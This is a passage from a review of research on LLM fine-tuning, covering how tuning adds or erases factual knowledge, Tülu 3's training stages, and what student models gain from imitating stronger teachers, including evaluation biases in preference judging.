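Facts from after the end of pretraining are a cleaner test, because the base model can't already know them. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after Llama-3 8B's March 2023 cutoff and wrote two questions about each. One asked for the fact directly, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. The other required a further step, such as naming that artist's father. The base model answered 8% of the direct questions and 12% of the two-step ones. After tuning on the events, it answered 65% and 37%. When the team first tuned the model on older two-step questions before tuning it on the events, it reached 81% and 55%. The training data included the direct questions, so those scores mostly measure memorization. The two-step scores show that the model could also use some of the new facts.

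New facts can come at the expense of old ones. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question about 170 times, with varying prompts, and called a fact unknown if the model never got it right. They then tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts. It learned the unknown ones much more slowly, and as it did, it began to get other questions wrong. A simple formula described accuracy on the test questions well:

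$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

The two *N*s are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far, and |*D*| is the size of the dataset. If half the examples are unknown, the formula gives about 41% when the model has learned only the known half and 36% when it has learned everything.

The choice of examples also mattered among the known facts. Tuning on facts that the model always got right led to a test accuracy of 40.5%, while tuning on facts that it got right only some of the time led to 43.6%. On the superficial alignment hypothesis, Gekhman and colleagues accept that most knowledge comes from pretraining, but conclude that the model "learns more than just style or format" because the selection of examples affects how well it uses what it knows. They tested a single model on short factual questions.

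*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer open models. Qwen 2.5 1.5B learned about 95% of 8,000 unknown facts, but its accuracy on known facts outside the training data fell by about 15 points from its peak. When the team updated only the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, the model learned the question-and-answer format but only 1% of the new facts, and it forgot almost nothing. At least in this setting, then, a model can learn the format without learning the facts. The superficial alignment hypothesis describes the fully tuned model poorly because that model learned new facts as well as the format, but it describes the attention-only model well.

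The forgetting was avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues saved a copy of the model early in training and added a penalty to the loss whenever the model's token probabilities moved away from the copy's. The drop shrank to about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. In another experiment, they taught the model which countries up to a million invented places were in. When the names resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after a million new facts. It never fell by more than 4 points when the names were random identifiers. The model learned all the invented facts in both cases, so the forgetting wasn't caused by a lack of storage. New facts seem to disturb old ones whose internal representations are similar.

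Tuning can thus add a lot of knowledge. Zhou and colleagues' claim that models gain their knowledge "almost entirely" in pretraining may still be accurate for ordinary instruction data, which rarely aims to teach facts. Yet even there, the facts in the responses affect the model's behavior. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, rewrote responses from the Open Assistant dataset so that the base model, Qwen 3 4B, already knew all, half or none of the factual claims in them. They then asked each tuned model for 500 short biographies. Evidence supported 51.8% of the claims made by the model tuned on known facts, against 39.5% and 39.1% for the other two. Much of the difference came from how willing the models were to answer, rather than from what they knew. The model tuned on known facts declined to write 214 of the biographies, and the others declined 13 and 4,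 although all three had seen the same number of refusals in training.

### Tülu 3 and rewards for correct answers

In *Tülu 3*, a project Wang advised, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) applied the lesson of the first Tülu study by choosing the skills they wanted, finding or generating data for each, and combining the results into a set of about 939,000 prompts with responses. Llama 3.1 8B scored 14.0 on MATH, a collection of competition problems, when trained on their older Tülu 2 data, and 31.5 when trained on the new set. Removing the math data lowered that score to 23.5 but hardly changed coding performance. Removing the data generated for particular skills lowered the score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 72.8 to 53.6. Average performance kept rising up to the full dataset, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a thousand examples are enough.

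Two more stages followed. In preference training, the model sees pairs of responses and learns to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one. In the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it attempts problems whose answers a program can check. These are the 8B model's scores after each stage:

| Test | Instruction tuning | Preference training | Verifiable rewards |
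|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school math) | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| MATH (competition math) | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 86.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 29.3 | 29.3 | 29.1 |
| Average of 12 tests | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |

Preference training contributed most of the later gains in math, and factual recall didn't change. The last stage helped mainly on the three tests it targeted, and its effect varied with model size. On MATH, it added 0.7 points for the 70B model and 7.4 for the 405B model.

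Scores still depended heavily on the base model. With the same instruction data, Llama scored 31.5 on MATH, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 49.4, and a version of Qwen with extra math in its pretraining scored 56.4.

The last stage maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(x)}\big[\,v(x,y)\,\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

where π is the model in training and *v* is 10 if response *y* to problem *x* is correct and 0 otherwise. The second term is a penalty, with weight β, for drifting away from π_ref, the model as it was before this stage. Unlike instruction tuning, this method gives the model no solution to copy. If every attempt at a problem fails, every attempt earns the same reward, and the model gets no hint of what a correct solution would look like. It can improve only by making more frequent what it already does some of the time, which is close to the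 definition of elicitation. Over many rounds, though, small improvements could add up to solutions that the base model would practically never have produced, and Lambert and colleagues' scores can't show where one turns into the other.

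## What a model gains by imitating a stronger one

In imitation, also called distillation, a weaker model (the student) goes through ordinary instruction tuning on responses written by a stronger one (the teacher). Unlike reinforcement learning, this gives the student complete solutions to copy. If tuning only brings out what a model learned in pretraining, the student should end up sounding like its teacher without becoming much more capable.

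In early 2023 many people expected more than that from imitation. Vicuna's developers put the quality of their model, a LLaMA tuned on ChatGPT conversations, at 90% of ChatGPT's. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested such claims.

### Copying ChatGPT

For "The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs", Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT. They used between 300,000 and 150 million tokens of imitation data, most of it from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on ShareGPT. About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitation models' responses to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, and rated about 70% of them as equal or better.

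On tests with known answers, however, adding imitation data left scores flat or lowered them, while using a larger base model raised them. This held for MMLU, HumanEval and Natural Questions (a set of short factual questions), and the final version of the study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (2024), reports the same for school math.

The students had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, untuned LLaMA did the same 13% of the time. The student trained on the most data did so 81% of the time, about as often as ChatGPT did when it answered a second time (83%). GPT-4 judged the tone authoritative in 57% of LLaMA's responses and 98% of that student's. In one example, a student explained the difference between two learning algorithms with an overview, a list and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but the content was completely wrong.

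Narrow imitation worked better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, starting from ten real ones. They also collected its summaries of 200,000 passages and tested that student on news articles, scoring word overlap with a reference summary. These are the results for LLaMA 13B:

| Training data | Natural Questions | News summaries |
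|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 20 | 27.3 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 15 | 30.7 |
| ChatGPT's responses for this task | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT itself | 31 | 39.9 |

The narrow data closed about two-thirds of the gap on the factual questions and half the gap on summaries. The student more likely learned to give its own knowledge in a few words than learned many new facts, since 6,000 generated questions could hardly cover the answers to the test. Natural Questions counts only exact matches, so part of the drop from 20 to 15 may come from wordier answers, as with the multilingual scores in the Tülu study. The results are therefore good evidence that broad imitation added little knowledge, but weaker evidence that it destroyed any.

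Gudibande and colleagues held a view of tuning much like the one in the LIMA paper. They concluded that open models needed better base models, because closing the gap by imitation would take an "unwieldy amount" of data. In the 2024 version, they dropped that phrase and acknowledged that imitation is useful for teaching a model to follow instructions and avoid toxic text.

### The reply in the Tülu paper

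Wang and colleagues respond briefly in their related-work section. They agree that models trained on existing datasets still fall well short of the strongest ones. But because the datasets' effects varied so much in their own experiments, they expect significant gains from imitation data if it covers a wide range of skills.

The best example from Wang's team is ShareGPT, which raised LLaMA 13B's math score from 14.5 to 27.0. Gudibande's team had found no gain in math from a mixture made up largely of ShareGPT conversations. Differences in training may explain the conflict. Wang's team trained on more of the ShareGPT data, with two passes instead of one and a learning rate (which sets how far each step moves the weights) a hundred times smaller.

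Other imitation data did much less for math. Alpaca lowered the score to 9.5 and Baize lowered it to 10.0, while GPT4-Alpaca raised it slightly, to 16.5. Baize consists of ChatGPT's conversations with itself, so imitating a strong model was not enough to improve math. ShareGPT's responses are nearly seven times as long as Baize's on average, and they answer requests from real users. But ShareGPT didn't help every model. LLaMA 7B's score fell from 10.0 to 9.5 after tuning on ShareGPT, although tuning on human-written chains of thought raised it to 27.5.

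Two comparisons within the study better isolate the effect of imitation. Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca contain the same 52,000 requests, but DaVinci003 wrote the responses in Alpaca and GPT-4 wrote those in GPT4-Alpaca. Replacing DaVinci003's responses with GPT-4's raised LLaMA 13B's math score by 7 points, its coding score from 29.9 to 36.6 and its MMLU score by 2 points, but lowered its multilingual score by 8 points. The teacher's responses therefore affect the model's skills, although only the gain in coding was large compared with the untuned model.

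The other comparison is between a mixture of four human-written datasets and the Tülu mixture, which adds three imitation datasets to those four. For the 65B model, the addition lowered the math score from 60.0 to 59.0 and MMLU from 60.4 to 59.2, but raised coding from 44.6 to 49.4. It also raised the share of responses that human judges found acceptable from 72.3% to 79.8%. These results support the reply for coding and everyday requests. In math, worked solutions written by people did just as well, so there is little evidence that the student models needed to learn from a stronger one.

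### The gap to ChatGPT and how ratings hide it

On average, the team's best model on each test reached 87% of ChatGPT's score and 73% of GPT-4's. No single model was best on every test, so these figures overstate how close any one model came. Tülu 65B averaged 56.7 across six tests, which is 78% of ChatGPT's 72.3 and 65% of GPT-4's 86.9. It beat ChatGPT only on the multilingual test and was furthest behind in coding, with 49.4 against 88.4. Wang and colleagues couldn't rule out that OpenAI's models had trained on some of the test questions. But 18 researchers and students who judged responses to 332 requests also found a gap, accepting 90.1% of ChatGPT's responses and 79.8% of Tülu 65B's.

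The paper contrasts this result with "prior claims" that models trained on open data can match ChatGPT, citing LIMA and Vicuna. Wang repeats the sentence, with both citations, in his dissertation. This is his most direct known disagreement with LIMA, and it concerns evaluation, not where a model's abilities come from. The criticism fits Vicuna better, because Zhou and colleagues never compared LIMA with ChatGPT, and in their own evaluation, people preferred GPT-4 to LIMA more often than not. Elsewhere, Wang's team cites LIMA with approval for showing that diverse training data matters.

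Preference evaluation scores a model by how often people or another model prefer its responses, and the way ties are counted can make a gap look small. In the Tülu study, people preferred Tülu 65B's response to ChatGPT's in 27.7% of cases, preferred ChatGPT's in 39.2%, and called the rest ties. If ties counted in its favor, as in the "equal or better" measure used for LIMA and in the imitation study, Tülu 65B would score 61%, even though people preferred ChatGPT's responses more often.

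Automated judges add their own bias. Wang and colleagues used AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 chooses between a model's response and DaVinci003's for each of 805 requests. Across the 13B models, the win rate correlated at 0.96 with the average number of distinct tokens in a response. The team also built a dummy judge that always picks the response with more distinct tokens. A linear fit to its win rates explained 91% of the variation in GPT-4's.

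Longer and more varied responses may really be better, so the correlation alone doesn't prove that the judge is wrong. Comparing models whose skills are known is more informative. Here is Tülu 7B beside the 65B model tuned only on human-written data:

| Measure | Tülu 7B | 65B, human-written data |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate | 48.6% | 43.4% |
| Responses people accepted | 68.7% | 72.3% |
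| MMLU | 44.8 | 60.4 |
| School math | 25.0 | 60.0 |
| Coding | 29.1 | 44.6 |

The difference in acceptance is about 12 responses out of 332 and could be chance. GPT-4 preferred the smaller model despite a difference in math that could not be chance. The mismatch is even starker for the 13B model tuned on chains of thought, which had one of the best math scores of its size but won only 6% of its AlpacaEval comparisons. An imitation model is especially likely to benefit from this bias because it most easily copies a long, confident style.

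### Students of reasoning models

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a new kind of teacher model. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a base model by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also began to write long chains of thought in which it checked its work and tried other approaches. After further training, the final model, R1, scored 79.8% on the same competition.

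DeepSeek then used R1 as a teacher. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the company tuned Qwen models with as few as 1.5 billion weights on about 800,000 examples curated with R1. The students outperformed the instruction-tuned versions of the same models. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the 32B and 70B students beat OpenAI's o1-mini in coding and math. These tests have checkable answers, so the students cannot have done well just by copying R1's style.

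This is more consistent with the earlier findings than it seems. Gudibande's team had found that imitation works when it targets a skill and that a better base model helps more than extra data. DeepSeek targeted a skill and used better base models. It also trained them on long worked solutions, while a typical ChatGPT response from 2023 gave mostly the finished answer.

It is harder to say whether the students learned something new. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, pretrained models have "substantial potential for complex reasoning", which post-training unlocks. The evidence is not entirely clean, because the pretraining data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, so some imitation had already taken place. DeepSeek also found that small models gained more from imitating R1 than from their own reinforcement learning. This could mean that the students learned solutions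 from R1 that they would not have found by trial and error, or only that imitation is a faster way to get the same result.

*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) tests this more directly using on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own attempts and training moves its token probabilities in those attempts toward the teacher's. The study measured how often a student solved a problem in a single attempt, and what share of the problems it solved at least once in many attempts. Distillation raised single-attempt accuracy for every student. But in all 27 combinations of training route, model size and benchmark, that accuracy stayed below the share of problems the student could already solve at least once before distillation. Distillation barely changed that share. The gains came from problems the student could already solve some of the time, which is fairly pure elicitation. Smaller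 students remained further below their teachers.

New abilities are also least likely to appear in on-policy distillation, because the student never sees a full solution by the teacher. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tests whether students can finish a correct solution that they might have to copy, given its opening part. Students with 0.6 billion weights managed this 71% of the time, those with 1.7 billion 85%, and those with 4 billion 92%. The study treats a solution as beyond a student's present ability if the student fails however much of it is given. By this measure, small students have more to learn, and larger ones can already nearly do most of what they copy. The benefit of distillation shrank over the same range of sizes, much as the MMLU gain from the Tülu mixture did with larger LLaMA models.

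A stronger teacher often helps, but not reliably. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) finds that the advantages of a stronger teacher, largely the extra training data it supplies, can outweigh the difficulty a small student has in learning from a much more capable model. It also advises checking that the student does better with distillation than without it, which is not guaranteed. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), students with under a billion weights gained 18.7 points on a summary task from a reasoning teacher, but only 0.6 points, indistinguishable from zero, from an ordinary teacher of the same size. Yet the best student at classification had learned from a third teacher, a 120B system, which fits Wang's view that different data builds different skills.

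*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) found a case where improving the teacher did not clearly improve the student. The teacher was a procedure that called a model 3 to 85 times per problem, and it nearly always did better with more calls. The student, Qwen3-1.7B, showed no such trend. Training more of the student's weights helped only a little, but a 4B student outperformed the teacher. The 4B model was presumably stronger to begin with, so switching to it is the remedy Gudibande's team proposed in 2023.

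Students may not need a stronger model. In *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (2026), a model learned from expert solutions without a larger teacher. The share of problems it solved at least once in 128 attempts was similar to what distillation from a Qwen model with 235 billion weights achieved. The expert solutions still came from outside the model, so this doesn't make the gain pure elicitation. But it does suggest that students benefit from the worked solutions themselves, regardless of who wrote them.

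Models trained on a stronger model's reasoning also copy its style, and this changes how they solve problems. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 40,000 chemistry solutions written by Kimi K3. Before training, Qwen3-8B went back to revise earlier steps in every solution. Afterward it did so in 12.6% of them, close to the 10.6% in the training data. Kimi K3 may have had little need to backtrack because its prompt asked for a concise answer and it had seen the correct product of each reaction, which Qwen3-8B has to find for itself. Training on these solutions largely removed the habit of checking work, whereas training on LIMO's 817 examples taught a model to do it.
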